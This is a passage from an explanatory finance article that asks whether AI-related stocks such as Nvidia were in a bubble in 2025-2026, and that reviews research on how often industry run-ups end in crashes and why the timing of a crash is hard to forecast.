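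They also pointed to circular deals, in which a supplier funds its own customers. In an example from Sun, Nvidia invested $2 billion in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which borrowed $12.5 billion to buy Nvidia chips. Most of the money came from lenders, so the deal is less circular than it sounds. But if xAI can't repay them, the loss falls on people who may not think of themselves as AI investors, and Nvidia loses a customer.

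Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming their chips would last too long. A company that buys a chip for $30,000 and expects it to last six years records a cost of $5,000 a year. If the chip is obsolete after three years, the true cost is $10,000 a year. In November 2025 he estimated that these companies would understate such costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The estimate depends almost entirely on how long chips stay useful. Rental prices for old chips, like the H100 price in the Polymarket contract, are better evidence of that than share prices.

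Bulls cited companies' sales as evidence against a bubble. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, pointed to strong earnings at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, though he called CoreWeave's unsecured debt an especially risky part of the boom. CoreWeave's chief executive said that its signed contracts more than covered its debts. Greenhaus also asked how many "canaries", or supposed signs of a collapse, there had already been in three years of false alarms. Ma lists several, including the panic in early 2025 over the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek, Burry's bets and a crash in South Korean shares. American stocks rose to new records after each one.

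This is a fair reason to distrust any single warning sign, but it is weak evidence that there is no bubble, because every bubble outlasts the warnings that come too early. Greenhaus spoke on 16 October, ten days after Nvidia's record. He didn't claim that the boom could go on forever, and said he could not tell whether interest rates had already reached the breaking point or would have to rise further.

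### Cisco, fibre and railways

Bears usually compare Nvidia with Cisco, which sold the equipment that carried internet traffic in the 1990s and lent its customers money to buy it. When those customers ran out of cash, they stopped ordering. Cisco's shares lost almost 90% of their value and did not regain their 2000 closing high until December 2025.

Bulls object that Cisco was far more expensive. Its shares cost well over 100 times annual earnings at the peak, whereas Nvidia's cost 34 times earnings at its October record, according to Phillips. This difference makes a fall on Cisco's scale less likely. But Nvidia's growth does not refute the comparison, because Cisco's sales also grew by more than half in the year to July 2000. The outcome depends on whether Nvidia's customers can keep buying.

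The bulls have a better argument about demand. After 2000, most of the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies had laid carried no traffic, whereas Microsoft and Amazon told investors in late 2025 that customers wanted more computing power than the companies could supply. Full data centres show that people want AI at today's prices, but those prices may not cover the costs. OpenAI expects to make losses through 2028, according to the Polymarket page.

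Sun puts the ratio of investment to revenue at 2 to 1 for the railway boom, 4 to 1 for the internet boom and 6 to 1 for AI. Sun also reports that Britain's railways earned only a quarter of what their builders had expected. The ratios are hard to interpret because whether revenue catches up with investment depends on how fast revenue grows. The railway comparison may also be too favorable to AI in one respect, because tracks and cables remained useful for decades after the original investors had lost their money, while a chip may be obsolete in a few years.

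### November and the first days of December

The fall in Nvidia's price had several causes that no bear had predicted. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, lists a board investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a report that Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars had reached China, and high inflation. Huang resigned on 11 November and later returned. Reuters reported on 20 November that the US securities regulator was examining Nvidia's accounts. If these events explain most of the fall, Burry correctly predicted that the price would fall, but not the main reasons for it.

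They can't explain all of it, because other AI companies were in trouble too. On 24 November Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price. On 4 December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter. With an hour of trading left that day, Nvidia and Broadcom were each down 8.1% and CoreWeave was down 12%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so investors seem to have been selling AI stocks in particular. Nvidia also faced reports that it might delay a quarterly filing due that day, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

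At $139, Nvidia costs about 17 times its adjusted earnings of $8.39 a share for the last four quarters. For a buyer to make 10% a year for five years and sell at 20 times earnings, Nvidia would need to earn about $11.20 a share, a third more than now, after a year in which its sales doubled. Tesla, by comparison, would need to multiply its profits about fiftyfold within ten years. Anyone who still calls Nvidia overpriced now has to argue, rather than point to the multiple, that its earnings won't last, either because customers will stop buying or because the accounts are wrong.

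## How often booms end in crashes

People compare Nvidia with Cisco because Cisco's boom ended badly, and booms that ended well are easy to forget. American health-care stocks more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained over 65% a year for the next three years. They did not fall seriously until 1981, and hardly anyone cites that boom as a precedent. To find out how often booms end in crashes, researchers have to list every boom before looking at what followed.

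### Forty run-ups in American industries

Greenwood and colleagues did this for American shares from 1926 to 2014, partly in reply to Fama's challenge. They sorted companies into 48 industries and looked for run-ups in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% over two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. The industry also had to be up at least 50% over five years, which ruled out most rebounds from an earlier collapse. An industry that qualified could not qualify again for two years.

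To count as a crash, a fall had to both start and reach 40% within the next two years. Under this rule, someone who called internet stocks a bubble in 1996 can't claim to have predicted the crash of 2000.

Of the 40 run-ups in the study, 21 crashed. Over the two years after qualifying as run-ups, the industries that crashed lost an average of 42% and the other 19 gained 46%. An investor who put the same amount into all 40 would have about broken even, and so would one who shorted all 40, before fees. Fama is therefore right that a steep rise does not by itself predict unusually low returns. But it does predict crashes, since 53% of the run-ups ended in one, compared with a 14% crash rate for an industry in an ordinary two-year period.

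The risk also grew with the size of the run-up. In the table, a further boom means a return over the next two years at least 40 percentage points above the interest on safe government debt. The last column covers a separate sample of non-US shares since 1985.

| Minimum run-up over two years | US run-ups | Crashed | Had a further boom | Crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 36% |
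| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 67% |

The 80% in the last row is based on only 15 cases, 12 of which ended in crashes. Many of the cases also belong to the same event. Of the 21 crashes that followed a doubling, four came after run-ups in 1928 and 1929 and five after run-ups in 1999 and 2000, and all 21 fit into about eight separate periods. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their statistical tests for this, but the evidence still comes from only those eight or so periods. The pattern is weaker outside the United States, partly because crashes are more common there anyway, occurring in 24% of ordinary two-year periods.

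On average, the American industries that crashed kept rising for six months after they first qualified and gained another 30%. Abroad, the averages were four months and 38%. Four of the American industries peaked in the month they qualified, whereas computer hardware qualified in March 1999, rose for 17 more months and gained another 113%.

Suppose a commentator had called a bubble each time an industry qualified. For the calls that ended in a crash, the average lead time would have been six months and the average overshoot 30%, much less than the 39 months and 288% for Greenspan's call on the Nasdaq. This is partly because of the deadline, since an industry that took three years to peak would count as a run-up without a crash. The calls would also have been right about direction in 20 of the 21 industries that crashed, where anyone who bought at the call had lost money two years later, even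 with dividends included. The exception was precious metals, which rose 108% in nine months from December 1979, then lost almost half their value, but still ended the two years up 9%.

The same calls would have been much riskier for a short seller. In nine of the 21 cases, the crash began within three months and the industry lost an average of 41% in the first year. In the other twelve, the industry gained an average of 22% in the first year, so a short seller who correctly predicted the crash would, on average, have been losing money a year later. Waiting for the fall to begin would also have been difficult, because in 17 of the 21 crashes the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

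### Signs that a run-up will crash

The odds that a run-up ends in a crash are close to even, so it would help to know which run-ups are dangerous. Greenwood and colleagues compared industries that crashed with industries that didn't on eleven features.

Before a crash, share prices had usually become more volatile. On a scale that ranks companies by volatility from 0 to 100, the industries that crashed had climbed 9 points in the previous year, while the others had dropped 3. In the industries that crashed, 34% of companies had also gone public or increased their number of shares by at least 5% in the previous year, against 22% in the rest. Younger companies had outperformed older ones, and the stock market as a whole was more expensive.

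Prices had also accelerated more in the industries that crashed. The second year added 123 percentage points to their two-year gain, compared with 91 in the others. Part of this gap exists because the run-ups that crashed were bigger overall.

Trading volume and sales growth, which investors often watch, did not help distinguish the industries that crashed from those that did not. Trading was unusually heavy in both groups. Sales grew quickly in both, and if anything slightly faster in the industries that crashed (29% a year against 23%). This weakens the argument that Nvidia's rising sales show there is no bubble, although the comparison covers whole industries, and few of them can have grown as fast as Nvidia.

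Anyone who tests eleven features at once has a fair chance of finding at least one that seems to work only because of luck. Researchers usually judge a difference by its t-statistic, which compares its size with the noise in the data, and accept a value of about 2 for a single test. For eleven tests, a strict correction raises the required value to about 3.01. Acceleration scores 2.99, the change in volatility 2.61 and new share issues 2.17, so none of them passes. Greenwood and colleagues also apply a more lenient correction, under which at least five features still help to predict returns.

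The sample from other countries is a better check. In that sample, acceleration scores 5.18, far above the threshold, while new share issues score only 1.57. Acceleration therefore has the strongest evidence, which is mildly encouraging for Sornette's group, whose model is also designed to detect it. But Greenwood and colleagues use acceleration to estimate whether a run-up will crash within two years, and they say they still cannot call the peak.

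### The whole market since 1792

Goetzmann and colleagues used a monthly index of 100 large American companies from 1792 to 2024 to count how often a large three-year gain was followed within five years by another gain of the same size or by a full reversal.

| Gain over three years | Months that qualified | Another gain of that size | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% | 158 | 30 | 29 |
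| 100% | 65 | 7 | 10 |

They conclude that, whatever the size of the initial gain, booms are more likely to lead to further booms than to full reversals. Their counts support this only for the smallest gains. After a 75% gain the two outcomes were about equally common, and after a doubling reversals were more common. Even after a 50% gain, there were more reversals than further booms in the first year (23 to 14).

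These are counts of months, and a single boom can supply dozens of them. The ten reversals after a doubling may all come from one or two historical events, which is why Goetzmann and colleagues warn readers to treat precise odds based on such counts as "anecdote, not evidence". The counts for the whole market therefore show very little about large booms, except that they are rare, since the index never doubled within twelve months in 232 years.

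Their tests on industries cover more cases. They first extended the study by Greenwood and colleagues to 2024, with small changes to the method, and found 48 run-ups. They then applied the same definition to 68 industries between 1871 and 1938, using prices collected by the Cowles Commission, an economic research group, and found 52. In both samples, the average price stayed roughly flat after the run-up, as in the original study.

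This is good support, because most of the older run-ups happened before the original data begin. But the two samples overlap between 1926 and 1938, so both contain the crash of 1929. The older prices are also monthly averages, which smooth out some of the sharpest rises and falls.

Goetzmann and colleagues also tested faster booms, in which an industry at least doubled in value in twelve months. They defined a crash as a loss of half its value in the following twelve. After such a boom, a crash and another boom were both much more likely than usual. They attribute this to volatility, since an industry that has just doubled in a year usually has prices that swing widely in both directions.

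### Why the two studies disagree about further booms

Greenwood and colleagues found that a run-up makes a crash more likely but not a further boom, whereas Goetzmann and colleagues found that it makes both more likely. Both findings can be right because the two groups define a further boom differently. Greenwood and colleagues count a gain of about 40% over two years, while Goetzmann and colleagues require another doubling in a single year.

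Suppose that two-year returns follow a bell curve, with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in ordinary times, but an average of zero and a standard deviation of 50 points after a run-up.

| Two-year return | Chance in ordinary times | Chance after a run-up |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 40% or more | 0.8% | 21% |
| Gain of 40% or more | 21% | 21% |
| Gain of 100% or more | 0.07% | 2.3% |

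Counting gains of 40% as booms would make booms appear no more likely than usual, while counting only doublings would make them appear over thirty times as likely. In the real data, seven of the 40 American run-ups led to a further boom as Greenwood and colleagues define it, and in three of those seven the industry more than doubled again.

The results also depend on whether researchers subtract the return of the whole market. When Goetzmann and colleagues use plain returns since 1926, the average return after a boom is much lower than usual, which fits the earlier study, but the difference disappears when they subtract the market's return. Industries tend to boom when the whole market is rising, and both then tend to do badly together. In the 21 cases that Greenwood and colleagues classify as crashes, the market itself lost an average of 13% over two years. A fund manager judged against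 an index may care only about returns relative to the market, but somebody with savings in AI stocks loses money in a crash whether or not the rest of the market also falls.

The two groups also measure crashes differently. Greenwood and colleagues count a fall from any later peak, so they class precious metals in 1980 as a crash even though a buyer was still slightly ahead after two years. Goetzmann and colleagues look at the return over the following year, so they may not record a crash when an industry rises and then falls back.

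Volatility probably does not fully explain the crashes. Greenwood and colleagues found that, among industries with equally volatile prices, those whose prices had doubled were still much more likely to crash. Together, the two studies suggest that after an industry has doubled and beaten the market by 100 percentage points, the chance of a crash within two years is about one in two and the chance of a further gain of 40% is about one in six. In the remaining third of cases, neither happens.

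### Analysts and journalists at the peak

Few whole industries have had booms, but single stocks have had thousands. Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School and Robin Greenwood studied 5,306 booms in American stocks between 1980 and 2023, in a paper circulated in 2025 under two titles, *Bubble Beliefs* and *Optimism Everywhere*. *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (Powell, 2026) describes their rules. Each stock had doubled in the past year and was still rising in the month it qualified. The company's market value was more than five times its sales or the accounting value of its assets, and the stock lost at least half its value within the next two years.

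Analysts did not predict the falls. At the peak they expected the average stock in this group to return 52% over the next year, and they forecast long-term earnings growth of about 30% a year, twice the market average. Powell, in *Nobody warns you before a bubble bursts*, adds that analysts expected a loss on only 7% of the stocks. The 52% is less remarkable given that they expected 35% from stocks in general, far more than stocks have ever returned for long. They were too optimistic about stocks in general, and more so about the ones that were about to crash.

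Short interest at the peak was about 5% of a company's shares, below the market average, and it rose only after the price had started to fall. The fee for borrowing these shares was high during the run-up and jumped near the peak, so short interest probably understated investors' doubts because some doubters could not find shares to borrow, as Ofek and Richardson argued about internet companies. High fees predicted crashes, but short interest did not.

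The press was little help. Fewer than 10% of articles about these companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and the proportion did not rise even after the crash began. Yahoo, the internet portal, was typical. According to Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, talk of a bubble in Yahoo picked up about a year before its shares peaked. While the price was collapsing, such talk was only about half as common as in 1997 and 1998, and it returned in 2003, after the crash had become obvious. GameStop, a video-game retailer whose shares small investors drove up in early 2021, was an exception, because journalists called it a bubble while the price was still rising.

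Counting uses of the word "bubble" may miss some of the doubt about prices. In *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, Lamont admits to avoiding the word during the internet boom, despite thinking American stocks were overvalued.

About three quarters of the stocks lost half their value within a year of peaking, and the rest took longer. The true delay must be even longer, because Stolborg and Greenwood left out stocks that took too long to fall that far.

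A more serious limitation is that every stock in their main sample crashed. Without a comparison to stocks that survived, the sample cannot show whether analysts' optimism helps predict a crash. Suppose that 1,000 stocks double and 670 of them later halve. If analysts are optimistic about 93% of the 670 and also about 93% of the 330 that survive, a stock with optimistic analysts has a 67% chance of halving, the same as any other stock in the group.

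Stolborg and Greenwood made this comparison in a wider sample that included run-ups without a crash. They write in the abstract, which Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025) reprints, that "optimism portends crashes". The effect is modest. Powell reports that when forecasts of earnings growth were one standard deviation higher, the chance of a 50% crash rose from 67% to 75%. Both figures are higher than the 53% for industries, even though a larger fall is needed to count as a crash, because individual stocks swing more than industries.

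Powell and Klement also conclude that a crash is less likely while many people are talking about a bubble. The evidence for this is thin. The press seldom warned before crashes, but showing that crashes are rarer after warnings would again require a comparison with the stocks that survived. Lamont suggests the opposite, that anyone who has to ask whether there is a bubble is probably in one or close to it. Lamont also points out that Stolborg and Greenwood studied single stocks, so their result may not apply to a boom that the whole country is arguing about.

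Powell applied the idea to AI. American Google searches for "AI bubble" rose by 950% in 2025, peaked in early November and had mostly faded by mid-January 2026. Powell wrote in January that November had probably been the safer time, because so many people were worried then. The Nasdaq 100 rose 29% between 20 November 2025 and early October 2026. But it was also higher in October than in January, when Powell warned that the danger had grown, so the episode gives little reason to prefer one theory over the other.

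### Google searches as a signal

Searches may be more useful as a measure of excitement than of worry. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* starts from the point that valuations are a weak tool for timing. Between 1990 and 2024, the S&P 500's price relative to its ten-year average earnings predicted returns over the next decade fairly well, but had no correlation with returns over the next year.

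The magazine's journalists then tried using Google searches to identify when a boom was about to end, on the theory that the end is closest when the most amateurs are looking it up. They checked recent crazes, including Bitcoin, Dogecoin, cannabis and space stocks, SPACs, and Cathie Wood's ARKK fund. In every case the price fell considerably in the year after searches peaked. For Bitcoin, GameStop, SPACs and ARKK, the price and the searches peaked at almost the same time.

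That would be better timing than almost any critic of Bitcoin or Tesla managed, but the test has the same weakness as the study of single stocks. The journalists picked crazes they already knew had collapsed, and they admit that many other surges in searches must have passed without a fall in prices. A peak in searches is also hard to recognise when it happens, because every new high looks like the peak until a higher one replaces it.

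When the article appeared, the outcome for AI stocks was still unknown. Searches for "AI stocks" had peaked in mid-August 2025, and The Economist noted that prices kept rising for weeks afterwards. Nvidia did not reach its record until almost fourteen months after that peak. Even if searches have since set a new high, making the August peak a false one, a trader who relied on it would have sold far too early.

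The article also suggests, half seriously, watching for famous sceptics to give up, as Julian Robertson did in March 2000. Michael Burry told investors in late October 2025 that he was closing his fund, more than eleven months before Nvidia's record.

### From a base rate to a dated forecast

In the studies of industries, a crash followed within 24 months in about half of the cases where prices doubled. This frequency in past cases is called a base rate. With one assumption, a forecaster can use it to estimate the chance of a crash in any shorter period.

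The assumption is that the hazard rate is constant, so that a crash is equally likely to begin in any month, provided that it has not begun already. If the monthly hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through one month is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through 24 months is that number multiplied by itself 24 times. This has to equal 50%:

(1 − h)^24 = 0.5

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/24) ≈ 0.028

The hazard rate is therefore about 2.8% a month. Dividing 50% by 24 would give 2.1%, which is too low because fewer run-ups are left to crash as time passes. The chance that a crash has begun within t months is 1 − 0.5^(t/24). The table compares this with the 40 run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues list, taking the price peak as the start of a crash.

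| Months after the run-up qualified | Chance with a constant hazard rate | Share of the 40 run-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16% | 28% |
| 12 | 29% | 48% |
| 24 | 50% | 53% |

The crashes began earlier than a constant hazard rate implies. At a constant rate, a run-up that has survived its first year has a 29% chance of crashing in its second. In the data, two of the 21 run-ups that survived the first year crashed in the second, or about 10%. Some of this difference comes from the definition of a crash, since a fall that began in month 22 had only two months left to reach 40%. These figures do not support the idea that a crash becomes more likely the longer a run-up goes without one.

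The month of a peak is also hard to predict. The most common peak month was the one in which the run-up qualified, when 4 of the 40 industries peaked. Even a forecaster who always chose that month would have been wrong 90% of the time.

A probability like 29% needs a fair way of being marked right or wrong. Weather forecasters have the same problem, and in 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a solution that many forecasting contests still use. In its usual form, the Brier score is the average of

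(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

For the question of whether each of the 40 run-ups would crash within two years, the scores are as follows.

| Forecast for every run-up | Brier score |
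|---|---|
| Certain to crash | 0.48 |
| Certain not to crash | 0.53 |
| 14%, the rate in ordinary times | 0.40 |
| 53%, the rate after a run-up | 0.25 |

Forecasting the base rate scores much better than being certain of a crash or certain of no crash. It scores only slightly better than forecasting 50%, because the base rate is close to 50%. A forecaster can do better by using the size of the run-up. Giving each of the 15 run-ups of at least 150% an 80% chance of a crash would have scored 0.16 on those cases. All of these scores are somewhat better than they should be, because the forecasts are based on the same run-ups used to test them.

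A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate would have given every run-up a 16% chance of starting to crash within six months and a 29% chance within twelve. The six-month forecast would have scored 0.21, a little better than a coin toss. The twelve-month forecast would have scored 0.28, worse than a coin toss, because so many of the crashes began in the first year.

A forecaster's score on a single run-up depends more on luck than on method. Computer software qualified as a run-up in March 1999 and peaked eleven months later. The constant-hazard forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 months would have scored 0.03, 0.50 and 0.25, an average of 0.26. A critic certain that the crash would begin within six months would have scored 1 on the first question and 0 on the other two, an average of 0.33. If software had peaked six months earlier, the same critic would have scored a perfect 0 on all three.

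Most bubble calls cannot get a Brier score. Of the nine Bitcoin calls compared earlier, only Fama's can. He was almost certain, so his score in January 2035 will be either nearly perfect or nearly the worst possible.

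## Why the date is harder to forecast than the fall

Forecasters can use the record of industry run-ups to put a reasonable probability on a crash, but it is little help in predicting the month. Economists have built several models of how a price can stay too high while many people know it is too high. The models differ on who is buying and why, and only some of them are any help in predicting when the crash will come.

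### Growth that pays for the risk

In 1982 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described a bubble that can last even if every owner knows that it will burst. They split the price into the fundamental value and a bubble part, which rests only on the hope of resale. Each month the bubble part vanishes with probability h, the hazard rate, and otherwise grows at a rate g. Investors who can earn r elsewhere, and who care only about average returns, will hold it if

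(1 − h)(1 + g) = 1 + r

g = (1 + r) / (1 − h) − 1

If r is 0.5% a month and h is 3%, the bubble part has to grow by 1.005 / 0.97 − 1, or about 3.6% a month. It then gains 53% in any year it survives. Its chance of surviving the year is 69%, so its average return is about 6%, the same as lending at 0.5% a month. An investor who knows all this has no reason to sell the asset or short it.

With a constant h, a bubble's age does not help predict when it will burst. The average wait is 33 months when the bubble starts and still 33 months after it has lasted ten years. The most likely month for the burst is always the next one, but the chance is only 3%. A forecaster who wanted a 90% chance of being right could name a window from the second month to the 98th, which is too wide to be useful.

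For the same bubble, a forecast that the price will fall below its current level, with no date given, is nearly certain to be right. Suppose the price is 100, half of it bubble and half fundamental value that grows by 0.5% a month. The fundamental value will take more than eleven years to reach 100, and the chance that the bubble bursts before then is over 98%. A forecast that names the month of the burst, however, has at most a 3% chance of being right.

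The growth rate of the whole price also rises slightly in this example, from about 2.1% a month to 2.6% after two years, because the bubble becomes a larger share of the price. The hazard rate stays the same, so models such as LPPLS, which treat acceleration as a sign that a crash is getting closer, could give a false signal.

The hazard rate, h, need not be constant. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a 1995 survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes Blanchard and Watson's suggestion that a bubble's chance of survival could depend on its age, or on how far the price has moved from fundamental value. If h rose from 3% to 10%, the bubble part of the price would have to grow by 11.7% a month instead of 3.6%, and a careful observer could take the faster growth as some evidence that h had risen. But the industry run-ups gave no evidence that h rises with age.

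Other economists doubt that such bubbles can exist among rational people. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, argued that speculation usually relies on inconsistent plans, because every owner intends to sell before the bubble ends and a fixed group of traders can't all do so. Such a bubble also needs an asset with no end date. A bond that repays 100 in 2030 can't have one, because everyone knows what the bond will be worth in 2030. Shares and Bitcoin have no such date, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

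A bigger problem is that investors in the model expect an average return of 6% a year and accept the risk of a crash, while the analysts in Stolborg and Greenwood's study of single stocks expected 52% at the peak. Those analysts don't seem to have priced the risk correctly.

### Waiting for the other sellers

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) assumes that over-optimistic buyers keep the price up and that professional investors could bring it down if enough of them sold. Each professional knows that the price is too high but doesn't know when the others found out.

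This example of the game uses invented numbers. A new technology brings good news, and share prices rise by 5% a month more than the interest rate. The rise is justified at first. At some unknown moment it stops being justified, but the optimists keep buying and the price keeps climbing at the same pace. Over the next 24 months the professionals notice this one after another, and none of them can tell whether they noticed early or late. The optimists can absorb the sales until half of the professionals have sold. The price then drops at once to fundamental value, and everyone who still owns shares takes the loss.

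A professional who has noticed gains 5% from staying another month, unless the crash comes. The rule is to sell when

hazard rate > (price growth − interest rate) / bubble's share of the price

Suppose also that the justified part of the boom had a 1% chance of ending in any month. In the solution, everyone waits about 4.7 months after noticing. The crash comes 16.7 months after the price first rose above its fundamental value, and the price falls by 57%.

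| Months since noticing | Latest possible crash | Monthly hazard rate | Expected monthly loss from staying | Monthly gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 months away | 6.5% | 3.7% | 5% |
| 2 | 14.7 months away | 7.3% | 4.1% | 5% |
| 4.7 | 12 months away | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 6 | 10.7 months away | 9.9% | 5.6% | 5% |

A professional who has just noticed the bubble might be the first, in which case the crash is 16.7 months away. But if many others noticed earlier, it could come tomorrow. Each month without a crash shortens the remaining window and makes a crash in the next month more likely, until staying invested is no longer worth the risk.

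The first professional to notice the bubble sells a year before the crash and misses a further rise of 82%, on top of interest. The one exactly in the middle of the order sells at the top. Everybody later is caught, including about a fifth of all professionals who knew about the bubble and were still waiting to sell. They all reasoned equally well and differed only in when they noticed. Druckenmiller's remark about the eighth and ninth innings describes the mistake of staying in too long. Isaac Newton made a similar mistake in 1720, when he sold his South Sea shares for £7,000, a profit of £3,500, then bought back in and lost £20,000.

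The professionals don't all sell as soon as enough of them know about the bubble, because they can't be sure what the others know. In the example, half of them know after 12 months, but it takes 24 months for half of them to know that half know. Brunnermeier's lecture slides show these levels of knowledge arriving at regular intervals (they know, they know that others know, and so on). The price crashes before they reach the second level. If all the professionals had noticed the bubble on the same day, each would have tried to sell just ahead of the rest, and it would have burst immediately. The further apart they notice it, the longer it lasts. If they notice it far enough apart, they never burst it, and it ends only when it reaches the largest size the optimists will support.

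News can speed up the collapse, even if it has no bearing on what the shares are worth, because it gives professionals an unexpected signal to sell together. If too few of them have noticed the bubble by then, the attempt fails and the price recovers. Those who sold learn that the bubble is younger than they feared, so they buy back in, and for a while the bubble is less likely to burst. This may explain the string of false alarms about AI stocks, each of which ended in new records. Someone like Dalio, who waits for a trigger, therefore has to know both that it will come and that enough professionals will have noticed the bubble by then.

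In the game, professionals can't see each other selling until the crash, whereas real sales push prices down. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge that a price which moved steadily with sales would reveal when the bubble began, but they argue that their main results would survive in a noisier market. They also don't explain why the optimists keep buying. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues suggest one explanation in *Extrapolation and Bubbles* (2016), which is that investors waver between chasing past gains and worrying that the price is too high. A forecaster would then have to predict both the news and how investors' attention will shift.

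There is good evidence that people knowingly buy overpriced shares. The hedge funds of 1999 did, and *Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs* (Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan, 2024) found the same in more than twenty years of Robert Shiller's surveys of American investors. When investors thought that others were too optimistic, they expected unusually high returns for the next one to three months and a reversal after that, but still recommended holding shares.

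Their timing was poor. A strategy that followed their average one-month forecast earned less than a savings account, with a Sharpe ratio (return above the safe interest rate divided by volatility) of −0.29. In the game, the professionals profit on average at the optimists' expense. But Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan suggest that many real investors believe they are exploiting less sophisticated people when they are mostly trading against others who have thought one step further.

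### The cost of being early

Unlike the professionals in the timing game, most people who bet against a bubble can't afford to wait, because they have to pay to keep the position open. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that this is a problem even for a bet that is certain to succeed.

"The Limits of Arbitrage" (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes two identical futures contracts for German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader buys the cheaper one, sells the other and puts down deposits totaling 6,500 marks. The two prices must be equal when the contracts end, so the trader will make 5,000 marks by holding both until then. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange demands another 5,000 at once, and a trader who doesn't have it must close the position at a loss. Betting against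 a bubble is much harder, because nothing forces the price to meet fundamental value on a known day.

Professional investors mostly use other people's money, which makes this worse. Clients can't easily tell a good bet that is temporarily losing from a bad one, so they judge the manager by recent results. In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, rescaled here, pessimistic owners are selling an asset worth 100. Specialist funds put all 20 of their capital into it, which holds the price at 90. If the owners become more pessimistic, the price falls to about 76. The funds lose 3.0 on their holdings, and clients withdraw another 0.6, so the funds have to sell some of the asset when it is cheapest. Had clients topped the funds back up to 20, the price would have fallen only to 80. When an asset is overpriced, the same pressure forces short sellers to buy near the top.

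Shleifer and Vishny list objections to their own argument. Withdrawals take time, and hedge funds can make clients wait longer. Funds also hold more than one bet, and some investors have money that no client can withdraw. They reply that lenders often demand repayment before clients do, and that a manager who fears withdrawals may give up before being forced to. Tiger Management's clients left in 1999 despite a longer waiting period, which supports the reply.

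How much the date matters depends on how a sceptic acts on the view. Suppose three people correctly think a stock is a bubble at 100. The price takes a year to climb to 300 and another year to fall to 60. One person sells a share short, another buys a put option that lets its owner sell a share at 100, and the third doesn't own the stock. The short seller's broker requires a cushion of 30% of the share price. A one-year put costs 18 and a two-year put costs 25.

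| Position opened at 100 | When the price is 300 | When the price is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Short one share, with 100 in reserve | Forced out at 154, down 54 | Still down 54 |
| Short one share, with 290 in reserve | Down 200 | Up 40 |
| One-year put | Expired, down 18 | Still down 18 |
| Two-year put | Down nearly 25 on paper | Up 15 |
| No position | 0 | 0 |
| Owner of one share, for comparison | Up 200 | Down 40 |

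A short seller needs almost three times the original price in reserve to hold the position until the crash. The table also leaves out the fee for borrowing the share. At 5% a year of the share's changing value, the fee is about 19 and cuts the profit from 40 to 21, a poor return on 290 tied up for two years. The buyer of a put risks only its price, but the buyer of the one-year put is also betting on when the share will fall, and gets the date wrong. If the price had bottomed at 120 instead of 60, the well-funded short seller would have lost 20 and the owner of the two-year put 25, even though the share had fallen 60% from its peak.

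A short sale is also a bet on timing, even though the seller never chooses a date, because the bubble has to burst before the seller's reserve runs out. In Blanchard and Watson's model, an asset whose whole price is a bubble, with a 3% chance of bursting each month, takes about twelve months to climb from 100 to 154. The chance that it bursts in that time is only 31%. A short seller whose reserve runs out at 154 will therefore probably lose money, even though the bubble is certain to burst eventually.

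Not owning the asset is the only one of the three that requires getting just the direction right. It has no deadline and costs nothing but the missed gain. That is easy for Damodaran, who didn't short Tesla in 2014, but a fund manager who sits out a boom can lose clients, as Robertson did. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) found that traders delay betting against a wrong price when they have to pay to hold the position and don't know when others will join them.

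### Buying to resell

If betting against an asset is expensive enough, pessimists stay out of the market and the price reflects only what optimists think. *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2002) shows that the price can rise above even what the optimists think the asset is worth.

Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth 100, and nobody can sell short. After news next month, one group will raise its estimate to 120 and the other will cut its estimate to 80, but nobody knows which group will be the more optimistic one. That group will then pay 120 for the share. So both groups are willing to pay 120 today, leaving interest aside, even though neither thinks it is worth more than 100. The extra 20 is the value of being able to resell to somebody more optimistic.

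In the full model this repeats without end, because each buyer also gets the chance to resell. The groups disagree because each is overconfident in its own source of information. The bubble is larger when they are more overconfident and when the company's future is more uncertain, which may be why bubbles form around new technologies. The groups also trade very frequently. A tax on each trade would reduce the trading, but Scheinkman and Xiong estimate that a tax of a little over 1% would shrink the bubble by only about a tenth.

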